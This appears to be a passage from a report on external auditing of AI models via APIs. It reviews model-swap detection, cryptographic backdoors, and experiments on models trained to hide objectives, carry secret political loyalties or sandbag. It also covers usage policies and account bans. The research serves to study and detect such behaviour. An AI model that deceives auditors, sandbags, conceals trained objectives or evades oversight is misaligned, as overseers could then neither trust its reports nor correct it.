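Customers learn about these changes only if the provider announces them, so researchers have looked for ways to detect a changed or swapped model from its replies. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the API, then measures how far apart the two sets of replies are. In a common version of this test, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and measures the distance after each shuffle. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

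The researchers compared several tests of this type and released 1 million replies from five models. The dataset includes replies from versions that were watermarked, served through APIs, or quantised, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money.

The number of replies such a test needs depends on how often the provider swaps the model. Suppose the genuine model starts 30% of its replies to some prompt with the same word, and a cheaper substitute starts 60% that way. If the provider swaps the model on every request, about 40 replies from each source give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If it swaps the model on only one request in ten, the rate in the API's replies is 33%, and the auditor needs about 3,800 replies from each source. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/f², where f is the share of requests on which the provider swaps the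 model. A provider that recognised the test prompts could answer them with the genuine model and escape detection.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) has since applied the method to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. It tested eight model configurations from three providers on four benchmarks. One provider's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave replies that were statistically different from the official ones on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. If the study tested every configuration on every benchmark, it made 32 comparisons, and one or two would probably show a difference by chance even if all the providers were honest. The evidence against this provider is stronger than a single such result, because both models differed on two benchmarks and a separate method for fingerprinting models supported the same conclusion.

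An auditor who buys cheap access from such a service could publish findings about the wrong model. Passing the test doesn't rule this out, because the test covers only the sampled replies, and *Real Money, Fake Models* cautions against treating a pass as proof that the service is faithfully serving the model. A different model could cause a failure, but so could a watermark, a quantised copy or a hidden instruction.

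Auditors can check whether an API serves a particular open-weight model by running a trusted copy themselves and comparing the outputs. If the model is closed, they can only compare against the developer's own API. This lets them check a reseller of OpenAI's models, for example, but not whether OpenAI itself serves the model it evaluated before release. They can still check whether an official API has changed over time by saving its replies to a fixed set of prompts with each audit and comparing them with new replies later, as long as they collect the first set before the model changes.

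## Whether deeper access finds more

Even if a developer gave auditors full reasoning traces, allowed prefill and switched off its filters, the auditors would still see only the text the model writes. Researchers disagree about how much more auditors would find if they could also inspect the weights and activations, or read the training data. Several experiments have tested this on models with known flaws, and the results favour white-box access less than the arguments for it suggest.

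### The argument for deeper access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make a case that rests on four premises:

1. A model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all.
2. Black-box methods therefore miss some flaws and give a misleading picture of others.
3. Auditors can find some of these flaws if they can see inside the model, or know how the developer built it.
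4. Developers can give auditors this access with little risk of leaks.

The claim about inputs is hard to dispute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. Auditors have to choose prompts by judgement, so what they find depends on what they think to try. They may still learn a lot from a random sample of realistic conversations, which gives an upper bound on how often a behaviour occurs in such conversations, though not on the worst thing the model would do on some unusual input.

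Casper and colleagues give several examples of how black-box tests mislead. A model's explanation of its decision tends not to match its actual reasoning. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access gives auditors several more methods. Gradients show how small changes to an input would affect the output, which lets auditors search for harmful prompts much more efficiently than by trial and error. Auditors can also alter the model's activations to see whether bad behaviour appears, or use fine-tuning to restore an ability that earlier training suppressed.

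Interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal computations into terms people can understand, might even provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Comparing its answers to conservatives and liberals can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. Showing that the model's activations don't encode whether a user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence that it treats them alike. In practice, a capable model almost certainly encodes what users say about their politics, whether or not it panders to them, so this test would rarely settle the question.

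The evidence that white-box methods find more is weaker for language models than for image classifiers. Gradients work well on images because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but text consists of separate tokens, which can't. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Many of their examples also concern whether someone can make a model misbehave, while alignment auditors need to know whether it has unwanted tendencies of its own.

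They also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, code, documentation and the results of internal evaluations. A developer could provide all of this without sharing the weights.

To prevent leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest special APIs that let auditors run white-box methods on the developer's servers without copying the model. Auditors could also work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing would apply to them. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an API both flexible and secure, because some internal values could help someone reconstruct the weights. This concern is reasonable, given Carlini and colleagues' attack through the ordinary API.

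### Backdoors that no query can find

The strongest theoretical support for the claim that black-box methods miss flaws comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, without the bank finding out.

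Such a backdoor needs two algorithms. One trains the classifier h and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite decision. If +1 means approval and −1 means rejection:

h(x′) = −h(x)

The company can build this backdoor with a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier checks whether one part of the application, such as the last few digits of the loan amount, is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier reverses its decision. Otherwise it behaves exactly like a classifier without the backdoor.

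Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier, and that no efficient algorithm can detect it by querying the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumption. For example, if a random guess at the signature had a 1 in 2^128 chance of succeeding, an auditor who made a billion guesses would have about a 3 in 10^30 chance of finding the backdoor.

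Access to the weights might expose this backdoor, because the construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the network. But Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor that nobody can efficiently detect even with all the weights and training data, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. They prove this for a network with a single hidden layer, so it may not extend to large language models, but it is a reason to doubt that white-box access would always be enough.

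Both results involve a backdoor that differs greatly from ordinary misalignment. It requires a malicious trainer with a secret key, and the inputs that activate it are so rare that normal users would almost never produce one. A model that becomes deceptive by accident has no such key and responds to situations that occur in real conversations, such as a chance to hide a mistake, which auditors can recreate. Even a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test relies on clues that an auditor could try to remove. The theorem is therefore most relevant to deliberate tampering, and we can't infer from it how often auditors miss flaws that nobody planted.

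### The case for black-box audits

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access, and that it has advantages over access to the training data, the training procedure, or the model's architecture without its weights. None of these determines how the finished model behaves. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness because of other choices the developer made. Querying the finished model provides evidence about the system that people will use.

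Black-box access also exposes fewer trade secrets and less private data. Auditors can run the same test on many models, repeat it cheaply, and try situations that haven't come up yet. Cen and Alur contrast this with auditing human recruiters for discrimination, which would take much of the recruiters' time and would fail if the recruiters hid their real preferences. Cen and Alur consider AI systems much better suited to such tests because the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice.

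This guarantee is plausible for software that scores job applications, but much less so for a frontier language model. The model could hide a preference if it suspects it is being tested, and a commercial service's filters could hide the model's own behavior.

Cen and Alur also offer a way to decide how much access an audit needs, which is to treat it as a hypothesis test. Let g(f) measure how far a system f exceeds some limit, so that it complies if g(f) is zero or less. The auditor then chooses between two hypotheses:

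H₀: g(f) ≤ 0 (the system complies)

H₁: g(f) > 0 (it doesn't)

Here the auditor presumes that the system complies unless the evidence shows otherwise. The developer has no incentive to provide more access, because a lack of evidence works in its favour. If the auditor instead presumes a violation, the developer has to supply enough evidence to prove compliance.

The access that an audit needs also depends on what g measures. New York City requires audits of hiring software that compare how often it selects people from different groups. These are averages, and an auditor with black-box access and a suitable set of applications can estimate them well. But a rule could instead require that no input in some set S causes more than a certain amount of harm, η:

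g(f) = max harm(x) − η, over all x in S

One harmful reply proves that a system breaks this rule, but harmless replies prove that it complies only if the auditor tests all of S or can make further assumptions.

Much of the disagreement seems to arise because Cen and Alur's main example concerns averages, while Casper and colleagues want assurance about the worst case. Their conclusions are otherwise compatible, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always sufficient. They note, for example, that it can't reveal the developer's intentions and that log-probabilities may sometimes be necessary.

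### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which four teams audited a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Anthropic's researchers had invented 52 errors that a reward model (a system that scores a chatbot's answers during training) might make. One was to score recipes higher if they included chocolate, even when it was unsuitable. The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned to pursue high reward-model scores in general. They also trained it never to admit to pursuing these scores.

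Three teams found the objective and listed the 52 errors. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found a very small set of training documents that described the errors.

It is harder to tell how much the model's internals helped. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. The researcher gave the model a prompt about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found one connected to the crucial documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the prompt worked equally well, and that search requires access to the data but not the weights.

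In another case, access to the model's internals did help explain its behavior. The model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, and a search of the training data for similar text found only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

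Four teams are too few to show how much access to training data helps auditors. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without the data. The teams also had different levels of access to the model itself, so the cause of the failure is less clear. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, partly because a real model may have no small set of documents that explains its flaw.

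### AuditBench compares the tools

A much larger experiment replaced the human teams with an AI agent. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some were obvious, such as flattering every user, and others were subtle, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All the models in the main experiment were versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

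Sheshadri and colleagues taught half the models through example conversations and half through documents that described the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using either corrected examples alone or a tougher method called KTO that also penalised confessions. Before this training, the models taught through documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and with KTO this fell to about 2%.

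The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 set-ups it could write system prompts and hold ordinary conversations, and in 12 of them it had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model, for 896 runs per set-up.

| Tool the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
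|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefill, user-turn sampling or raw text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Automated prefill | 51.6% |
| Automated user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

In user-turn sampling, the target writes the user's next message. In raw text completion, it continues text outside the chat format. For the automated versions, a second model wrote many different prompts for the tool and returned all the results to the agent.

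The other white-box tools were more useful than honesty steering, but only on easier models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessions, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher KTO training, they did three to four percentage points worse than ordinary chat. On the hardest models, which combined KTO with training on example conversations, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

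Extra tools could worsen this agent's results because it had a limited budget and sometimes used it badly, although in principle an auditor can always ignore the extra access. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the agent then investigated. When the agent had Petri's results, it questioned the target about a third as often as without them.

The best tool also depended on the behaviour. One document-trained model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this in only one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. It found the bias in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle (a model that describes another model's activations in words), and 15 with automated prefill. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Automated user-turn sampling,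 in which the target writes the user's messages, found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder training against confessions. The target repeatedly invented users who worked at Anthropic.

Even so, ordinary API customers may not have all the access they need. The three best tools require control over the format of the conversation, which many commercial APIs don't provide. Customers of those APIs are closest to the agent that had only ordinary chat, which succeeded 35.5% of the time. They could copy part of the automated approach by having a second model write varied prompts. The most similar tool in the experiment was Petri, but most of its standard scenarios are about sabotage, which few of the hidden behaviours involved.

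AuditBench is also a better test of today's tools than of white-box access in general. Sheshadri and colleagues had to heavily filter the output of two white-box tools before the agent could use it, and they expect better tools and more capable agents to improve the results. But fine-tuning a model to have one specific behaviour may leave unusually clear traces in its activations, so white-box tools might do worse on a flaw that developed gradually.

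### A loyalty that questions don't reveal

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors do badly because they don't know what to look for. They trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encouraged extreme and harmful action in about 70% of conversations. With other users, including those whose views favoured a different politician, the models nearly always behaved normally.

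The researchers then tried five black-box methods: direct questions, two kinds of prefill, raw text completion, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. They repeated these methods with increasing amounts of information about the secret, and ran Petri audits.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
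| 3 | The above, and what activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Models can have secret loyalties, and which politician this one favours | 17% |
| 5 | Both the politician and what activates the loyalty | 40–50% of Petri audits |

The rates for levels 1 to 4 come from the five methods, while those for level 5 come from Petri on the three main models. At level 5, the auditor mostly confirms something it already knows. Even then, the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of audits before any loyalty training, so this test couldn't distinguish a loyal model of that size from an ordinary one.

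Knowing what activated the loyalty didn't help unless the auditor also knew the politician. But an auditor who suspected the right politician could confirm it by comparing results from prompts that named different politicians. In one test of the 7-billion-parameter model with full information, the five methods detected the loyalty in 18% of replies when the prompts named the right politician and in 4–8% when they named one of four others.

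Trying every possibility would be expensive. Checking 200 politicians against 50 possible conditions, with 20 Petri audits for each combination, would take 200,000 audits, or $300,000 at the earlier estimate of $1.50 per audit for Claude Opus 5.5.

Access to the training data could make the loyalty easier to find. Lamerton and Roger mixed the examples that taught the loyalty into a larger set of harmless conversations, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations for how concerning they were. When loyalty examples made up 12.5% of the data, Haiku gave its highest rating to seven conversations, five of which were loyalty examples. At 3.125%, it gave that rating to three, one of which was a loyalty example. Haiku probably missed more than half of the loyalty examples in each sample, but an auditor might need only one to know which politician to ask about.

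These examples encouraged users towards extreme acts, which makes them fairly easy to recognise. The researchers warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write training data that looks innocent. They didn't test any white-box methods, so their results don't show whether access to the weights would have exposed the loyalty. With only 30 replies for each combination of model, method and level, a difference like that between 10% and 17% means little.

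### Searching for sandbagging with the weights in hand

The UK AI Security Institute tested how well auditors with access to model weights could detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. A blue team had the weights of all five from the start and had to identify which ones were sandbagging.

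The red team made the sandbaggers hard to tell apart from the honest models. One sandbagger, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated a much weaker Llama model unless its input contained a password, so its mistakes looked like those of a model that couldn't do better. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The red team also gave two of the three honest models odd habits to attract suspicion, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages mid-reasoning.

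In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and checking the models' activations for signs of deception with simple classifiers called probes. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and was confident that only Cedar, which was not honest, was fit to deploy.

In the second phase, the blue team could also fine-tune the models. Cedar improved greatly after the team trained it on a single correct answer, so the team raised its estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also correctly cleared one of the honest models, but it dropped its correct suspicion of Oak. It ended with two correct judgements out of five, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

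The methods need different kinds of access, and the researchers learned more about them after the game:

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and prompting | Queries | Missed Cedar and raised suspicion of honest models |
| Deception probes | Activations | Signalled deception in one sandbagger, but also gave false alarms |
| Training on a correct answer to the same task | Fine-tuning | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but also improved some honest models |

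The probes outperformed the black-box methods, and the blue team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had relied on the probes more. It didn't trust them because it had no good way to check whether they were working. It also ran out of time to train Oak on a correct answer to a hacking challenge. Taylor and colleagues think this would probably have exposed Oak, though picking the right test is much easier after learning the answer.

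Fine-tuning is more useful for measuring capabilities than for detecting sandbagging, because a model that wasn't sandbagging can improve with training in the same way as one that was. Auditors can fine-tune a model without seeing its weights if the developer offers fine-tuning through an API.

Sandbagging in current models may be easier to catch than the experiment suggests. The red team trained the behaviour in directly, so the models could sandbag without reasoning about it. Sandbagging that arises from a model's reasoning could be visible in its reasoning trace. Black-box methods also mostly worked in a practice round with simpler models, although the blue team missed one sandbagging model.

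### Weights, data or a good hypothesis

Black-box audits are good at catching behaviours that appear in many ordinary conversations. In AuditBench, the agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to create an emotional bond through chat alone. Black-box audits are much less reliable when a behaviour appears only in a situation that the auditor hasn't thought of, such as a conversation with an Anthropic researcher. They can also fail when a model pretends to lack an ability, because the text looks the same as it would if the model really lacked it.

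Auditors seem to lack a good hypothesis more often than anything else. With two AuditBench models, the auditing agent had useful evidence but didn't work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The other model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this clearly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

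Weights and training data are valuable largely because they suggest hypotheses that auditors wouldn't otherwise consider. Auditors can then often test these with ordinary queries. For example, after the sparse autoencoder pointed to AI regulation, the agent confirmed the model's bias by asking it about policy. Sandbagging is an important exception, because the blue team could suspect a particular model of underperforming on a particular task and still be unable to confirm it from the model's answers, which is why fine-tuning helped.

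Of the two, training data has the stronger evidence so far, at least for initially finding a flaw. Three of Anthropic's teams made their breakthrough using it, and a small model found traces of a loyalty in a sample of training data that black-box methods missed without a strong hint. Developers could give auditors some of this benefit without releasing the data, for example by running searches for them or sharing the findings of internal evaluations.

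However, these experiments probably overstate how much training data would help with a real frontier model. The researchers planted every flaw, usually by training the model on examples or documents that showed or described it. If a model gradually learned to deceive people because training occasionally rewarded deception across millions of ordinary tasks, there might be no document that reveals it. Auditors would then depend more on white-box tools, which have not yet shown a consistent advantage even on planted flaws.

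## Accounts flagged under usage policies

The obvious way to test a hypothesis about a model's behaviour is often to ask the model for that behaviour. To find out whether a model will help plan an attack, for example, an auditor has to write messages like those of a user planning one. Developers scan API traffic for such messages and can close the accounts that send them, which would leave an outside auditor with no access.

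An auditor's risk of being flagged depends on what the audit tests. Souly and colleagues' sabotage test used ordinary research work, which needn't include any request for harm. The risk is much higher for tests of whether a model cooperates with misuse, and for scenarios that involve hacking, dangerous biology or self-harm.

### What the terms allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't define the phrase. It might only mean using GPT models to probe somebody else's systems, but it more naturally means testing OpenAI's own models without an invitation, which would cover almost every auditor with a customer account. OpenAI also permits research, evaluation and benchmarking "within these boundaries". That sentence is in the rules on training other models, so it may not override the ban, and a cautious university lawyer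 would probably assume that it doesn't.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has no general ban on safety testing. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Customers may not bypass Claude's guardrails without prior authorisation, and Anthropic counts "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as bypassing them. Whether an audit breaks the rule therefore depends on its method. For example, an auditor can probably leave another firm's server within Claude's reach but may not tell Claude to break into it.

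| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | No "unsolicited" testing | No general ban |
| Bypassing safeguards | Banned | Banned without prior authorisation |
| Hidden reasoning | No attempts to extract it by getting around safeguards | No rule that names it, but the ban on bypassing guardrails probably applies |
| Training on the model's outputs | Banned for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Banned for any AI model without prior authorisation |
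| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | By authorisation, with published criteria only for governments |

The rule on training can affect auditors too. A team would need Anthropic's permission to fine-tune a small open model on Claude's transcripts for use as a cheap judge. Anthropic also bans sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. If an auditor threatens Claude with deletion for 30 turns to see whether it resorts to blackmail, a classifier could flag the conversation under this rule, although the auditor could reasonably argue that the threats had a purpose.

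OpenAI's services agreement for business customers prohibited reverse engineering as of May 2025, though OpenAI may have revised it since. It defined the term to include model extraction and any attempt to discover the underlying components of its services. Carlini and colleagues' attack would clearly break this rule, and a study that used replies to work out which hidden instructions or filters a service applies might too. A customer who violates these restrictions also loses the agreement's protection against claims for indirect losses.

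Google and xAI have had similar rules. Google's prohibited use policy of December 2024 banned attempts to get around safety filters, but Google said it might make exceptions for scientific, educational or other reasons. Its Gemini API terms also forbade customers to reverse engineer or extract the models. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 told users not to circumvent safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or had xAI's permission. Both companies may have changed the wording since then.

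None of these exceptions gives an auditor a standing right to test. When OpenAI grants one, it applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions, so an auditor who thinks of a new scenario partway through a study might have to ask again. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) covers only government customers and gives foreign intelligence analysis as its example. Anthropic also adjusts its filters for some verified customers, but the programs it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences, not misalignment research.

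### From a refused request to a closed account

Developers usually have several options short of closing an account:

| Step | What happens | Effect on an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Refused request | A classifier or the model declines | One run lost |
| Warning | The account holder gets an email | Time to stop or explain |
| Tighter service | Replies arrive late, or the developer limits use | Slower runs, and perhaps a more cautious model |
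| Identity check | The user submits official ID and a live selfie | The auditor is no longer anonymous |
| Suspension | Requests stop working | The study ends, at least for now |
| Appeal | The developer reviews its decision | Delay, with an uncertain result |

OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide, which covers GPT-5 and later models, describes how OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can also delay streamed replies to a suspicious user while it runs more checks.

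A Petri-style audit could reach such a threshold quickly. The target receives the whole conversation again at every turn, so if the auditor agent writes something alarming on turn six of 30, the same words appear in 25 requests. If the auditor agent runs on the same provider, its own requests contain them too, and the judge receives them once more at the end. OpenAI doesn't say whether it would count this as one incident or more than 50.

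Anthropic says that hitting one of its real-time blocks doesn't by itself indicate a violation, which should reassure auditors who do so by accident. But Anthropic may warn customers, slow or limit their use, or suspend or terminate their access as soon as it suspects a violation. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that warnings to API customers depend on continuing violations across the entire account, so an auditor who shares an account with colleagues can't judge the risk from one project's traffic alone.

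Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun asking some users for a passport or other government ID and a live selfie. A spokesperson said this applied to a small number of cases that showed signs of fraud or abuse. Most academics could easily pass such a check, but proving their identity wouldn't give them permission to run their tests.

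Customers of both companies can appeal. Users must log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's form, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review from their own accounts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, assuming that most were decided in the same period.

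These figures don't show how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. The number of appeals was only about 3.5% of the number of bans, and many of the people who didn't appeal may have been running fake accounts in bulk and abandoned the banned ones. Bans are also rising fast, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason or type of customer, so we can't infer anything about researchers from them.

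### Who loses access when people share an account

A university may buy API access through one organisational account that hundreds of staff and students use. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account and explicitly counts students as users. One doctoral student's audit could therefore cause a linguistics department to lose access.

OpenAI offers a partial solution: customers can attach a stable identifier to each person's requests, which lets OpenAI block one person without blocking the whole organisation. But OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, and it asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A student auditor who used an identifier would therefore protect their department but risk a block that couldn't be lifted. As of June 2026, OpenAI mentioned suspicious biology and chemistry as grounds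 for these blocks, so an audit for flattery or dishonest accounting was unlikely to cause one.

Anthropic launched a similar feature, user profiles, on October 20, 2026, for customers who run a platform or gateway, or who resell access. They create a profile for each of their own customers and send its ID with every request. Anthropic says it can then penalise one end customer instead of the whole organisation. On October 21, Anthropic added fields that show whether it has restricted or banned a profile. Before user profiles, customers could pass hashed user IDs to help Anthropic pinpoint violations, according to Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*.

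A company that runs alignment audits for many clients through one account could give each client a profile, so that one client's biology tests would be less likely to stop everyone else's work. A university with its own gateway could presumably do the same for each laboratory. Anthropic says a penalty can be limited to one profile, but doesn't promise that it will be.

Profiles may also make an auditor more likely to lose access if Anthropic considers the share of suspicious requests as well as their number. A few hundred alarming prompts are a tiny fraction of a university's combined traffic, but they could be most of the traffic in a profile for one audit project. Separating the auditor from everyone else would still protect the university. A profile also doesn't prove that someone is a genuine researcher. It records details such as a country and a hashed email address, but Anthropic's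 *User Profiles* notes that these come from the platform and that Anthropic doesn't verify them.

Anthropic prohibits customers from using another account to get around a ban, and from giving access to someone it has banned, so a colleague who lends a suspended auditor an API key puts their own account at risk. An audit that uses one provider for the target, the auditor agent and the judge is especially fragile, because a suspension cuts off all three.

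### What the developer keeps

Developers also see the tests. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their prompts and replies after processing them. For Claude Fable or Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic requires 30 days of retention unless it expressly authorises zero data retention. Without that authorisation, an auditor's scenarios, including unpublished ones, stay on the servers of the company under audit for 30 days.

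In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to delete a former customer's content within 30 days of the end of the contract, except for abusive content, which it could keep where the law required it or where this was reasonably necessary to prevent harm. OpenAI defined abusive content as inputs or outputs that break its restrictions, which include its usage policies. If uninvited safety testing breaks those policies, the transcripts of an alignment audit could count as abusive content even when nobody was at risk.

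This matters most for tests that an auditor wants to reuse, because the developer could train the next model to pass them. OpenAI's agreement prohibited the company from using customers' content to improve its services without their consent, which should prevent this. But it allowed OpenAI to use the content to prevent abuse, and it's unclear whether that includes training a filter to recognise the auditor's prompts. If it does, the API could refuse the same test six months later, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

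### Documented cases

The clearest suspension of a researcher involved an image generator rather than a language model. In a January 2024 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, a film artist, showed that Midjourney could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. They reported that Midjourney banned Southen after he published his first results, and banned him again after he opened a new account to continue. They were able to finish the study only by using a new account to get around a ban, which Anthropic's current rules prohibit.

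A case from September 2024 is closer to alignment auditing. Shortly after OpenAI released o1, *Ars Technica* reported that the company was emailing people who tried to get the model to reveal its reasoning, warning them to stop and threatening to cut off their access to the model. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who ran generative AI bug bounty programs at Mozilla, complained that the warning got in the way of his safety testing. Some users said that merely mentioning a "reasoning trace" had triggered a warning. It isn't clear that OpenAI went on to ban any researcher.

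There seems to be no public, well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a leading developer suspending an alignment evaluator's account. The documented cases are milder. For example, OpenAI refused calls from Slater and colleagues' auditor agent, but the team apparently kept its account.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often suspensions happen, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that they are rare. A researcher who hopes to get an account back has a reason to stay quiet. OpenAI's services agreement also prohibited both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission, which could discourage a suspended university from complaining. But researchers publish many critical audits of these companies' models, and widespread bans against them would be hard to hide.

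### The tests that auditors leave out

The threat of suspension can distort an audit even if no one is ever suspended. An auditor who depends on one account for a two-year project has good reason to drop the few scenarios most likely to get the account suspended. These will often be about weapons, hacking or serious violence, where bad behaviour would matter most.

Suppose an auditor plans 100 scenarios. The target behaves badly in 1% of runs of each of the 80 mild ones and in 10% of runs of each of the 20 severe ones, for an average of 2.8%. If the auditor drops 15 of the severe scenarios to avoid having the account flagged, the average falls to 1.5%. Readers of the paper can't tell why the rate is lower unless the auditor mentions the omission, because an untried scenario, unlike a run blocked by a filter, doesn't leave a refusal in the log.

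The error can also go the other way. Developers train models hardest against the most blatant harms, so a target might behave perfectly in all 20 severe scenarios. Its true average would then be 0.8%, and dropping 15 of them would raise the published figure to 0.94%. Either way, the published audit contains less evidence about severe behaviour than the auditor set out to collect.

Uneven enforcement also distorts comparisons between developers. If one company enforces its rules more strictly, auditors may give its models gentler tests, and those models will tend to score better as a result. Running only the scenarios that every provider tolerates makes the comparison fairer but limits the tests to the mildest ones. Auditors who run open-weight models on their own hardware have no account to lose, so the published evidence on severe misbehaviour may come disproportionately from models less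 capable than the ones people worry about most.

The size of this effect is hard to measure, because even researchers who report dropping scenarios, as in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, may have had several reasons for doing so. Auditors could make it easier to measure by publishing the scenarios they planned and saying which ones they left out and why.

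### Why developers can't just exempt auditors

Developers can fairly reply that an auditor's prompts look the same as an attacker's. Suppose 10,000 attackers and 50 auditors send similar requests for help with a cyberattack. A classifier that flags 90% of the attackers based only on the prompts will also flag about 45 of the auditors. A more lenient classifier would flag fewer auditors, but it would miss roughly 200 more attackers for each auditor spared.

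Exempting recognisable audit tools wouldn't work. The code and standard seeds for one such tool, Petri, are public, so if a developer let through anything that looked like a Petri audit, attackers would copy the format. They could also easily claim to be researchers. Anthropic has a similar problem with edited conversations. It accepts that these can be legitimate, but they are also common in distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts.

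This is a strong argument for automatic filters and for temporary holds on suspicious accounts. It is a much weaker defence of a permanent ban after a human review, because the reviewer can look beyond the prompts. An auditor can supply a university address, a research plan written before the test began and a publication record. These are harder to fake than a prompt, though a determined attacker could fake some. The argument also doesn't explain why OpenAI prohibits uninvited safety testing in general, since a rule against causing harm would already cover the attackers.

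## Safe harbor for good-faith evaluation

Developers could keep their usage policies but promise not to enforce them against researchers who act in good faith. Security researchers call such a promise a safe harbor. It protects only those who follow stated rules, such as reporting a flaw to the company before publishing it.

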